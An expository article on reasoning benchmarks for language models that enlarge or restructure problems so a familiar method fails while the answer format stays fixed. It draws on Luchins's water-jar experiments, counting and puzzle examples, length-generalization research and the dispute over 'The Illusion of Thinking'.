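# Testing whether language models can change method: reasoning benchmarks that alter a problem's scale and keep its answer format fixed

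## Why a correct answer does not show how it was reached

Researchers test large language models on subjects such as mathematics and logic using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of problems with known answers. A model's score is the share of problems it gets right, which does not show whether the model worked a problem out or reproduced something from its training data. One family of benchmarks is designed to distinguish these. Its makers take a familiar kind of problem, enlarge it or change its structure until the usual method of solving it fails, and ask for the same kind of answer as before, such as a single whole number. A model that still answers correctly has probably changed its method.

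A model's usual way of solving problems comes from its training. In the first and longest stage, a program adjusts the numbers inside the model so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model attempts many problems, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the outputs with correct answers more likely. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a shortcut that happens to work is rewarded as much as a sound derivation. The Decoder reported on research at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which this kind of training raised first-attempt accuracy but reinforced familiar patterns and gave the models no new strategies. That research predates the models of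 2026, so it is only a reason to test current models.

Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working towards its answer. The trace alone does not show how the model reached that answer, because a model can recite a worked solution as easily as an answer.

A problem is out of distribution when it differs in a stated respect from the problems in a model's training data. The respect has to be stated because a problem can have new numbers but be familiar in every other way. Contamination means that the training data contains test problems, close variants of them, or their solution methods. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025), a survey of reported scores, counted a benchmark as solved once a model had reached 80% on it, and found that nearly all the unsolved ones were recent. Scores often fall when a harder benchmark arrives, and the survey offers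 two explanations: the new problems are more difficult, or contamination had inflated the scores on the old ones. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

### What a model can repeat

The answer to a famous puzzle is the easiest part of its solution to repeat, and a model can produce it without working through any of the steps. A model can also repeat the full text of a solution, including the steps, which looks much more like reasoning.

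*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that models reused both the answers and the reasoning of familiar puzzles. The study tested them on "unpuzzles", famous puzzles with small rewrites that make them easy. The reasoning models o3 and R1 often gave only a final answer, and when it was wrong, it was usually the answer to the original puzzle. Other models wrote out solutions with assumptions or steps from the original. In the most extreme cases, which the study labels "delirium", the text was nearly identical to the old solution. Even models built to reason at length gave the original's solution about a fifth of the time. When the study put the same easy problems into a different setting, every model did better. So the models could solve many of these problems, and the familiar wording caused some of their errors.

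*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 variants that keep the structure of the reasoning but change surface details and solutions. The models were close to perfect on the originals but did clearly worse than people on the variants, often repeating a solution that no longer fit. The reasoning that solves the original puzzles would have worked on the variants too.

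Third, a model can repeat a method without checking that it fits the problem. This is harder to catch because changing the names and numbers in a problem makes a remembered answer wrong and a remembered text no longer match the question, but a remembered method still works. Reusing a method is usually a good thing, and most of school mathematics is learning methods to reuse. Here, a familiar method means a solution procedure that a model has practised or has probably met often in training. The model goes wrong when the problem changes in a way that matters to the method and it uses the method anyway.

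*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) deliberately produced this failure. Its problems came from a psychological test. In one example, the total cost is the sum of two prices. The modified versions kept much of the wording (about 76% similar by an automatic text comparison) but changed the mathematical principle. Accuracy dropped sharply, and Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 solved none of the modified problems. Of the errors that the study sorted by cause, 95.9% came from applying the original problem's method, and the remaining 4.1% came from new steps that contained mistakes. People fell back on the original method less often. The percentages describe 2024 models and are out of date, but sorting errors by cause is still useful.

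A model can also identify the change in a problem and still solve the original version. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a variant of the Fibonacci rabbit puzzle, which normally asks how a population grows from one breeding pair. In the variant, the pair is permanently infertile. A model without extended reasoning concluded that the population stays constant. The reasoning model dismissed the literal reading as trivial, assumed the infertility was temporary, and returned to Fibonacci growth. This single example does not show how often this happens. *MedEinst* (2026), a medical diagnosis benchmark, distinguishes between cases where a model never mentions the decisive evidence, mentions it but still settles on the most likely diagnosis, or invents a mechanism to make it fit. The benchmark illustrates the last error with a case from GPT-5 (2025), which resembles the reasoning model's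 error in the rabbit puzzle.

It isn't always clear where one method ends and another begins. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave language models familiar tasks with altered rules, such as adding 27 and 62 in base 9. In base 10 the sum is 89. In base 9, where each column carries at nine, 7 + 2 leaves 0 and carries 1, then 2 + 6 + 1 leaves 0 and carries 1, so the sum is 100. A model that answers 89 has used the base-10 procedure, and its answer includes a digit that doesn't exist in base 9. It seems defensible to describe base-9 addition either as a different method or as the same method with one setting changed. MIT News, reporting on the research, calls the usual version of such a task the default and the altered version the counterfactual, and says that people often overestimate models' reasoning abilities.

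### Luchins's water jars

Psychologists met the same difficulty in people long before language models existed. The best-known demonstration is Abraham Luchins's 1942 monograph. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, traces the idea to unpublished experiments by Zener and Duncker in Berlin between 1925 and 1930. In those experiments, people who had got used to one kind of solution usually overlooked an obvious and simpler one, while control groups tended to find it.

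In Luchins's version, the solver has three unmarked jars of known size, A, B and C, and has to say how to measure out a given amount of water. According to Shulman, the first six problems can all be solved with one rather complicated recipe: fill B, pour off enough to fill A once and C twice, and keep the rest (B − A − 2C). The next two, called "critical" problems, can be solved with either this recipe or a much shorter one. The ninth, the "extinction" problem, can be solved only with the short recipe, and the last two are critical problems again. The table works through one problem of each type.

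| Type of problem | A | B | C | Goal | B − A − 2C | A − C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set (practice) | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| Critical | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Extinction | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

On the extinction problem, the practised recipe leaves 42 units in the jar, but the goal is 25. Filling jar A and pouring off enough to fill jar C leaves 25, and someone who had not practised the recipe would find the problem very easy.

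Luchins tested thousands of people of all ages. Shulman reports that in one group of college freshmen, 77% of the solutions to the first two critical problems used the long recipe. Luchins called the effect Einstellung, German for "attitude". Psychologists also call it a mental set. *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* describes it as happening when earlier exposure to similar problems triggers a familiar but inappropriate solution and stops people from considering alternatives.

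Shulman made a reasonable objection to the critical problems. Someone who knows the long recipe well can apply it in seconds, and would probably take longer to look for the short one. Continuing with the old method may then be sensible rather than blind. The objection doesn't apply to the extinction problem, because the old method gives the wrong amount there.

Crooks and McNeil (2009) replicated Luchins's experiment in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*. They gave 81 undergraduates 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems, followed by Luchins's critical and extinction problems. On the first two critical problems, 79 of the 81 got both right, but only 24 used the short recipe on both. A marker who checked only whether the solutions were correct would have missed that most of the students did not use the short recipe every time.

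The amount of practice mattered, too. Luchins had claimed that practice problems beyond the first made no difference, without systematic evidence. Crooks and McNeil found that they do:

| Practice problems | Short recipe on both early critical problems | Solved the extinction problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
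| 40 | 7% | 43% |

A single practice problem was enough to make most people pass over the short recipe when the practised one also worked. Many more practice problems were needed before people commonly failed the extinction problem, which only the short recipe solves. The groups were small, and the trend on the extinction problem was barely statistically significant, so I wouldn't rely on the exact percentages.

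People who fail may still be looking for another solution. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* summarises think-aloud studies in which solvers searching for an alternative kept starting with the wrong element, one that belonged to the solution they already knew. Shulman cites an experiment by Rokeach in which people with less time to reflect gave more rigid solutions, and Luchins had seen a similar effect under time pressure. The counterpart to time in a test of language models is the budget, meaning the reasoning length, attempts and tools a model is allowed on one problem.

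The comparison with people holds quite well, since in both cases a practised method crowds out a better one, but the practice comes from different places. Luchins's subjects got theirs in the experiment, where he could count it, while a language model gets most of its practice in training, in amounts that outsiders can only guess at. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) tried something closer to Luchins's experiment by putting worked examples into the prompt. For the three models tested, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, the examples improved accuracy but left the number of solution steps unchanged. The study interprets the models' need for more than one step as a sign of mental set. That seems weak, because writing out more steps is not the same as persisting with a method that has stopped working.

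### Three ways to change a problem

A tester can change a problem's surface without changing the method that solves it. For example, the tester can replace the water with milk and the jars with cans holding 31, 61 and 12 litres, then ask for 6 litres. The long recipe still works, because 61 − 31 − (2 × 12) = 6. Such changes test whether the solver was repeating an answer or a text. GSM-Symbolic uses a program to change school word problems in this way. A model that passes has shown that it can reuse a method, but not whether it could drop one.

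A tester can also make the problem larger while keeping the method valid. With jars of 21,304, 127,911 and 3,088 units and a goal of 100,431, the method is still B − A − 2C, and only the arithmetic is longer. The scale parameter is the number that sets a problem's size, here the number of digits in each jar's capacity. Increasing it tests whether a solver can still carry out the method when it requires more steps. Accuracy may drop because the solver makes arithmetic errors or exhausts its budget, so a drop does not necessarily show a failure to change method.

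Even a small change to a problem can make the familiar method fail. If jars A, B and C hold 14, 36 and 8 units and the goal is 6, both the practised method, B − A − 2C, and the shorter A − C work. *Mind the Trap*, a study of mindfulness and rigid thinking, includes a problem in which jar B holds 39 units instead, so the practised method gives 9 while A − C still gives 6. This is a forced-change item, a test problem on which the familiar method fails or takes too much work while another succeeds. It tests whether the solver can find that other method. Enlarging a problem can be enough to create a forced-change item, if the familiar method is to list every case and the cases become too many to list.

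Benchmarks use different names for these changes. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit a simple perturbation if the original method still works and a hard perturbation if it doesn't. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls it exploratory generalization when a solver must extend the same method to harder cases, and transformative generalization when the solver must switch to another method.

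The solver of a jar problem writes down the recipe, so the answer shows the method, which is not true of most mathematics benchmarks. If a problem can be solved by either method, as Luchins's critical problems can, and asks only for a number, a correct answer doesn't show which method the model used. The number is evidence about the method only when the familiar method would have produced a different number or could not have finished within the budget.

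Wrong answers are harder to interpret. Crooks and McNeil could blame practice for the later failures because 95% of people with no practice solved the extinction problem. Nobody has an unpractised copy of a commercial language model for comparison. Researchers who train their own model can control some of its practice. Others have to rely on control items, which are problems enlarged in the same way as the forced-change items but still solvable by the familiar method. If a model solves the control items but fails the forced-change items, size alone is a poor explanation for the failures, though the new method may be harder than the familiar one.

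## Choosing a problem whose familiar method breaks as it grows

One of OMEGA's counting problems is a good example because its familiar method is easy to carry out by hand. Sun and colleagues ask how many distinct five-letter words can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, where any string of letters counts as a word. The usual approach is case analysis, in which the solver lists the possible combinations of letters, counts the arrangements of each, and adds up the counts. For example, three c's, one a and one t have 5!/3! = 20 arrangements, since swapping identical c's doesn't change the word.

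| c's | a's | t's | Arrangements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 30 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| | | **Total** | **130** |

The matching test problem is about words of length n, made from a supply of n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Case analysis still gives the right answer, but it now has to cover nearly every way of dividing n positions among three letters. There are C(n+2, 2) = (n + 2)(n + 1)/2 of these splits, and three are impossible because they need n copies of a single letter. That leaves C(n+2, 2) − 3 cases, or 18 at n = 5 and 1,888 at n = 60.

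A much quicker method is to start by counting the words as if the supply of letters were unlimited. Each position could then hold any of the three letters, giving 3^n words. The limited supply rules out only the three words that repeat one letter throughout, so the answer is 3^n − 3. At n = 5 that is 240, the same total as the 18 cases give.

Subtraction would have been a poor choice for the original problem. Of the 243 five-letter strings, 113 use too many of some letter, and counting those takes 15 cases instead of the six needed to count the valid strings directly.

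### Comparing the cost of each method with the budget

Let C1(n) be the number of steps the familiar method takes at scale n, C2(n) the number the alternative takes, and B the budget in the same units. A forced-change item needs C1(n) above B and C2(n) well below it. At n = 5 the alternative already takes fewer steps, but that isn't enough to force a change, because a model can easily get through the familiar method's 18 cases. The item then resembles Luchins's critical problems, where both methods worked.

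To find the crossover, the size at which the familiar method exceeds the budget, a tester has to estimate how many tokens the model uses per case. Tokens are the fragments of text, each about the length of a short word, that language models read and write, and the models' limits are usually set in tokens. The reasoning traces from small problems give a rough estimate. If each case takes 100 tokens and the budget is 128,000, the model can work through 1,280 cases. Case analysis needs 1,272 cases at n = 49 and 1,323 at n = 50, so the crossover falls between those two sizes.

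The familiar method may still fit at n = 60. At 100 tokens per case it needs 188,800 tokens, which is too many, but a model that writes more tersely and spends only 50 tokens per case needs 94,400, and the crossover moves up to n = 71. A solver may also notice that 30 c's, 20 a's and 10 b's have as many arrangements as 10 c's, 20 a's and 30 b's, and count all such matching splits together. That cuts the work at n = 60 to 330 cases, or 33,000 tokens at 100 tokens per case. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model changed method. A wrong answer near the crossover is no more informative, because the model may have run out of tokens with a few cases left or made one slip in a very long sum.

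The remedy is to make n much larger, which adds almost no work for the alternative method. At n = 500, case analysis needs 125,748 cases. Even counting matching splits together and allowing only 50 tokens per case, it would take about eight times the budget. Repeated squaring gives 3^500 in 13 multiplications. The full answer has 239 digits, so a tester would ask for its remainder after division by some fixed number.

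| Method | n = 5 | n = 60 | n = 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One case for each split | 18 | 1,888 | 125,748 |
| One case for each group of matching splits | 4 | 330 | 21,083 |
| One case for each number of c's | 5 | 60 | 500 |
| Words to subtract from 3^n | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The third row of the table is hard to classify. A solver can fix only the number of c's, say k, and let every other position hold either of the remaining letters. That gives C(n, k) × 2^(n−k) words for each k, apart from a small correction when k is 0. At n = 500 this takes 500 cases, or 50,000 tokens at 100 per case, which is within the budget. The solver still works case by case but no longer lists most of the splits. Whether this counts as a change of method depends on the definition, which the tester should settle before looking at the scores.

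The rule also requires a workable method to fit the budget, and this needs checking too. Sun and colleagues checked it for a different family of OMEGA problems, which involve counting the ways to distribute letters among boxes of fixed capacity. They wrote a program to solve one of the hardest problems and counted 1,059 search steps. At an assumed 20 tokens per step, that comes to 21,180 tokens. The smallest context window (the most text a model can handle at once) among the models they tested was 128,000 tokens. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, still scored zero at that level, even with dozens of attempts. A model may not write out the same steps as the program, but the token estimate would have to be about six times too low before lack of space could explain the failures.

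A tester also has to work out how hard a problem is at each size, because a bigger problem isn't always harder. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study of puzzles, treated difficulty as rising steadily with size. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that one of those puzzles, River Crossing, was hardest at a middle size. The small versions had few solutions, but those were easy to find, and the large versions had many more solutions.

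When the familiar method becomes too slow, a model may switch to a worse one. In the travelling salesman problem, the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Five cities allow 12 different round trips and eight allow 2,520. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports that frontier models set the problem up formally for five cities but used greedy heuristics for eight. A greedy heuristic takes whatever looks best at each step, such as the nearest unvisited city, and often misses the shortest route. Sometimes it does find the shortest route, and then a model can get the item right with the wrong method. A tester can run the greedy method on every item beforehand and discard those it solves.

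### Other ways to make a method fail

The test version of the letter-counting problem is larger than the original, but it also relaxes a constraint. The supply of letters rules out nearly half of all strings in the original and only three in the test version, which is why subtraction is so quick there. Enlarging the problem without relaxing the constraint would not have had the same effect. Words of length 60 from 58 c's, two a's and two t's still fall into only six cases, so that problem could serve as a control item.

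Raising the degree of a polynomial can make a method fail, however much computation is available. One of OMEGA's practice problems asks for the roots of −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240. A standard theorem gives every fraction that could be a root, and testing them turns up 3, 5 and −4/9. The test problem is x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0. Here the only candidates are ±1, ±2 and ±4, and none of them is a root, so the familiar method fails after six quick tests.

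The substitution x = t − 2/t solves the equation by turning it into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is quadratic in t⁵. One solution is t⁵ = 8, which gives x = ⁵√8 − ⁵√4, or about 0.196. The substitution depends on a relationship between the coefficients 10 and 20. If the tester changes the 20 to 21, it no longer simplifies the equation, and the solver has to approximate the answer numerically. A tester can easily break the alternative along with the familiar method, and an item with no workable method can't show whether a model can switch.

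Other methods depend on a symmetry, which the tester can remove. Six people can sit at a round table in 5! = 120 ways if rotating everyone counts as the same seating. If one chair is painted red, rotated seatings count as different and the answer is 6! = 720. An answer of 120 then indicates that the solver used the old formula.

Some of OMEGA's published examples are small enough that the familiar method is still practical. In one, the solver counts the paths across a 10-by-10 grid, moving only right or up, with a wall that has a single gap at the top. A solver who notices the gap gets the answer, 10, almost immediately. But brute-force search, which Sun and colleagues name as a familiar tactic for small grids, also has only ten paths to find. In another example, the solver integrates the product of two five-term polynomials. A pattern makes most of the terms cancel, but multiplying everything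 out takes only 25 small products. These items test whether a model notices a shortcut, but it can answer them correctly without one.

A third example, which affected a result, describes a chain of circles, each built from the one before, and asks for a distance after five steps. The distances follow a pattern, but a solver can also work through the five constructions and get 7 + 3√2. Sun and colleagues trained a model on ordinary circle problems and then tested it on problems of this sort. Its accuracy rose by 10 percentage points, the only notable gain in their seven tests of transformative generalization. When they read the model's reasoning, they found that it still used naive methods, which were enough to solve the simpler variants.

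*X-RAY* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes constraint refinement, which adds a condition that narrows down the existing solutions, from solution-space restructuring, which changes the form the solutions take. It reports that models cope fairly well with refinement and much worse with restructuring. Its example of restructuring is a puzzle in which the solver has a fixed number of postage stamps in two denominations and must find the smallest number of stamps of the larger denomination that makes every amount from 1 up to some limit possible. The tests varied the limit, the number of stamps and the denominations, and harder versions added a third denomination. As more of these quantities varied, GPT-4o and o4-mini could solve a narrower range of problems, and GPT-4o's range shrank faster.

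Enlarging the stamp problem doesn't always require a new method, though. With 20 stamps worth 1 or 5 cents, b of them fives, the total value is 20 + 4b. To reach a limit L, b must be at least (L − 20)/4, and at least four 1-cent stamps must remain to fill the gaps between multiples of 5. The same reasoning works for every limit up to 84, but adding a third denomination breaks the formula. The printed question asks for every amount from 1 to 100, which is impossible because only twenty 5-cent stamps add up to 100, and they can't make 1 cent. Gao and colleagues check their generated problems with a solver, so the scored problems may well be sound, but the error shows how easily changing the numbers can leave a problem with no answer.

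The example of refinement also has a weakness. The original task is to count the numbers below 1,000 that are divisible by 3 and contain only the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7, and the refinement adds the condition that the digits must sum to a prime. A number is divisible by 3 only if its digit sum is, and the only prime divisible by 3 is 3, so the digits must sum to 3. With the allowed digits, the only such number is 3, however high the limit is raised. For that divisor, the extra condition makes the problem much easier for anyone who notices this. The contrast between refinement and restructuring is plausible, but these two examples don't strongly support it. The newest model in the study was GPT-5, from 2025.

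### When the model can run code

Code execution changes C1 drastically. A model that can write and run a program doesn't have to write out 125,748 cases. It writes a short loop, which takes about as many tokens at n = 500 as at n = 5 and runs within seconds. An item that forces a change of method without tools may therefore not force one when the model can run code.

To make the model need a new method again, the tester has to limit running time as well. At n = 1,000,000,000, looping over every split means checking about 5 × 10^17 cases, which would take roughly 16 years at a billion cases per second. Computing the remainder of 3^n − 3 takes about 40 multiplications. The in-between method, with one case for each number of c's, is now a bigger problem for the tester, because a fast program may be able to check a billion cases.

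The effect also depends on which familiar method the model turns into code. A program that generates every word works at n = 5, but it will never finish at n = 60, where there are about 4 × 10^28 words. For a model that starts with such a program, n = 60 is still a forced-change item. Code can also make the new method easier to find. Running the case analysis for n = 2, 3, 4 and 5 gives 6, 24, 78 and 240, each 3 less than a power of 3. A model could guess the formula from that list without understanding why it holds.

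For optimization problems, such as planning routes or packing loads, a model can hand the calculation to specialised software called a solver. The model must still describe the problem correctly, and *Large Language Models as Optimizers* identifies the constraints as the main bottleneck. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, models often misapply the constraints that stop a route from splitting into separate loops. The survey also notes that a model can get the best possible value with only half of the required constraints, when the missing ones happen not to affect it. A tester can guard against this by removing each constraint in turn and keeping only items whose answer changes each time.

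*OPT-Engine* (2026) found a similar weakness. Accuracy held up when the testers made the wording more complex or changed the quantity to optimize, but fell substantially when they added even simple constraints, under both solution approaches they tried. The study attributes this to models relying on textbook versions of these problems, which are probably common in their training data. That may be right, but accuracy could also have fallen because an extra constraint is one more thing to get wrong. When a model can use tools, changing what it has to describe seems a better test than adding more cities.

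### Why a learned procedure can stop working at a certain size

A network trained from scratch can carry out a procedure perfectly up to the size used in training and fail soon after, however much room it has. Experiments on such networks show that the cost rule is often wrong to assume that a model could carry out its familiar method at any size if the budget allowed. Researchers call success beyond the training size length generalization.

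Lake and Baroni gave an early demonstration in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). They trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, to turn commands such as "jump around right" into lists of actions. When they held back a random fifth of the commands for testing, the best network got 99.8% right. When they instead trained on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested on commands that need 24 to 48, the best network got 20.8% right.

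In the network the researchers examined most closely, nearly all the successes were at the shortest test lengths, and success dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions. This is another reason to distrust items just past a limit, since a procedure can work slightly beyond its training range without being general. Some of the errors came from stopping at the wrong point, since accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2% when the researchers gave the best network the correct output length.

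Later work qualified the conclusion. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) found that well-tuned networks with attention, a mechanism for looking back at any part of the input, did generalize to some degree on the same data. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up in which convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones but made unsystematic errors. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues studied the question in large language models, using tasks such as integer multiplication. Sun and colleagues place their tests of combined skills in the same line of work.

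*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Many tasks involve updating a state step by step. To decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, one can start at "even", read from left to right, and switch between "even" and "odd" at each 1. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than the number of steps. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a solution in which the number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the input. For the odd-or-even task, one layer can add up all the 1s at once and then check whether the total is odd.

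The shortcut gives correct answers at the trained length, but a network trained only on totals up to 40 has not been trained to classify 41. Liu and colleagues found that the shortcuts their transformers learned generalized poorly, including to unseen lengths. Training the networks to write down intermediate states steered them towards the step-by-step solution. Current reasoning models routinely write out intermediate steps, so they may avoid some of these failures, and the 2022 results don't establish limits on them.

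Two procedures can also perform equally well at the training size. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026), Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues trained small transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers. Each network learned one of two procedures, depending on its random starting values, and both were perfectly accurate on random lists of that length. The procedure that relied on a single attention layer failed on longer lists, while the one that used two layers kept working almost perfectly.

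Much of the difference seems to come from numbers that are close together. Sixteen numbers drawn at random from 1 to 512 lie about 30 apart on average, so consecutive numbers such as 207 and 208 are rare. They become more common as lists get longer, and a list of all 512 numbers consists entirely of them. The single-layer procedure handles consecutive numbers badly, which hardly matters with 16 numbers, but Gatmiry and colleagues could make it fail on short lists too by giving it a run of them. A larger problem may therefore expose a flaw only because it contains more of some rare feature, and a tester who can identify that feature may not need the larger problem. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the single-layer procedure did better on longer lists, so more elaborate procedures don't always generalize better.

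The point at which a procedure fails also depends on how the model was trained. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) found that performance on problems longer than those in training peaked and then got worse as training continued. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the problem considerably. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier experiments in which models trained to add 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit ones, even with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Training on 30-digit numbers was enough for some success with 60-digit ones.

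Yang and colleagues also proved a limit for idealised transformers with two or more layers. No algorithm can calculate, from the size of the procedure to be learned, a training length that guarantees correct behaviour at every greater length, even if the learner sees every possible example up to that length. Real computers store numbers with fixed precision, and for transformers limited in that way such a length exists, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the procedure.

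When someone tests a commercial model, a failure at n = 500 therefore has two possible causes, even with an ample budget. The model may have kept to a method that required too much computation, or it may have switched to subtraction but made errors in multiplications longer than any in its training. Asking for the remainder after division by 1,000 makes the second cause much less likely, because the model can keep only the last three digits after each multiplication.

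## Keeping the answer the same kind and length at every scale

The answer to the letter-counting problem, 3^n − 3, grows from 3 digits at n = 5 to 239 digits at n = 500, so a model that has found the formula can still fail by miswriting a digit. Testers can largely avoid such failures by keeping the answer format (the type, length and range of the required answer) the same at every scale.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the answer gets much longer as the puzzle grows. The puzzle has three pegs, with n disks stacked on the first in order of size, the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The same method works at every size. The solver moves the top n − 1 disks to the second peg, moves the largest disk to the third, and then moves the others on top of it. The shortest solution takes 2^n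 − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent. Its chance of writing L moves without an error is p^L. At p = 0.999, a model that used the right method throughout would complete the 1,023 moves for 10 disks about 36% of the time. Its chance of completing the 32,767 moves for 15 disks would be about 6 in 10^15. Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success, so accuracy drops steeply over a few sizes even if the error rate per move never changes.

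Real errors don't seem to be independent. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that p^L fits models' results badly. They proposed a formula in which small errors build up over a long text until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. It has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of plausible ways the output can go wrong. If q is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)), where c is the length of the task. The table compares the two formulas, with r set so that they agree at 10 disks.

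| Disks | Moves | Independent errors, p = 0.999 | Accumulating errors, q = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 100% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 83% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% | 11% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | 2.7% |

When errors accumulate, accuracy stays almost perfect up to eight disks, then falls to a tenth by eleven. On a graph, this would look like a sudden loss of ability.

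### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported this kind of drop in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). They tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked each one.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2^n − 1 |
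| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one gap | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Roughly proportional to n |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks into a given order | Roughly proportional to n |

The entry for River Crossing is approximate. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) derives solution lengths for all four puzzles but gives no single formula for River Crossing, because the length also depends on the size of the boat.

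Every model's accuracy fell to about zero once a puzzle was large enough. In the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models also started writing shorter reasoning traces, although most had plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, accepted this conclusion and presented the study as evidence that even reasoning models can't reliably reason beyond their training distribution.

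The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days and blamed the design of the experiments. Claude Opus did most of the writing, and Lawsen later described the piece as a joke filled with errors, as The Decoder reported. Some of its objections are still correct, so each needs checking separately.

Lawsen's first objection was that the move lists were too long for the models to write. At 10 tokens per move, the list takes 40,950 tokens for 12 disks and 81,910 for 13, so 12 is the most that fits within the 64,000-token limit. Shojaee and colleagues accepted the concern about very large puzzles and removed all results above 12 disks from their revised version. Even 12 disks may have been too many, because the prompt told models to include the complete list whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning, and writing it once there and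 once in the answer takes 81,900 tokens. But the limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the list takes only 2,550 tokens.

An earlier version of Lawsen's reply put the limit much lower, at six or seven disks, because it assumed that models write out the whole list again after every move. Commenters pointed out that they don't, and Lawsen moved the calculation to an appendix. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (October 2025) still repeats the mistake, describing the format as requiring the full sequence at each step.

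Lawsen then argued that the models were cutting their answers short. Some outputs did end with a remark about not making the answer too long. This explains incomplete lists of moves, but not the wrong moves that Shojaee and colleagues found long before the end. With 10 disks, the first error typically came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves, and with eight disks, it came after about 40 or 50 of 255.

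Random slips could explain the early errors, but not if they happen at a constant rate. A model that makes an error once in 100 moves should solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, about 73% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. It also got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12. Its error rate seems to have risen with the size of the puzzle, perhaps because a larger puzzle is harder to keep track of or because the model approached it differently.

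The second objection was right. A boat that holds three people can't get six or more pairs across, and Shojaee and colleagues used that boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs. They therefore marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. In the revised version, they drop those puzzles and argue that their conclusion still holds because most of the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

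*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model had little trouble with three pairs, so not all reasoning models of 2025 shared the early failures. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. These are easier than their size suggests, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, which keeps every actor beside the right agent. Repeating this gets everyone across in 197 crossings.

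Lawsen also noticed that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding one that is merely valid. The prompt printed in the revised version no longer asks for the shortest solution.

### Asking for a program, and the counter-replies

Lawsen asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, rather than for the long list. He reported very high accuracy with answers under 5,000 tokens, whereas the list would have needed about 327,670. He acknowledged in a footnote that there were too few trials for a proper statistical test.

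Asking for a program keeps the answer short, but the standard program is the same for three disks as for 15, so the size of the puzzle no longer matters. The program is also a textbook example, and Shojaee and colleagues objected that such programs are probably in the models' training data and that writing one doesn't show that a model can work through the steps. The objection seems fair, but Lawsen's test still shows that the models could reproduce the method, which makes it hard to blame the original failures on not knowing it.

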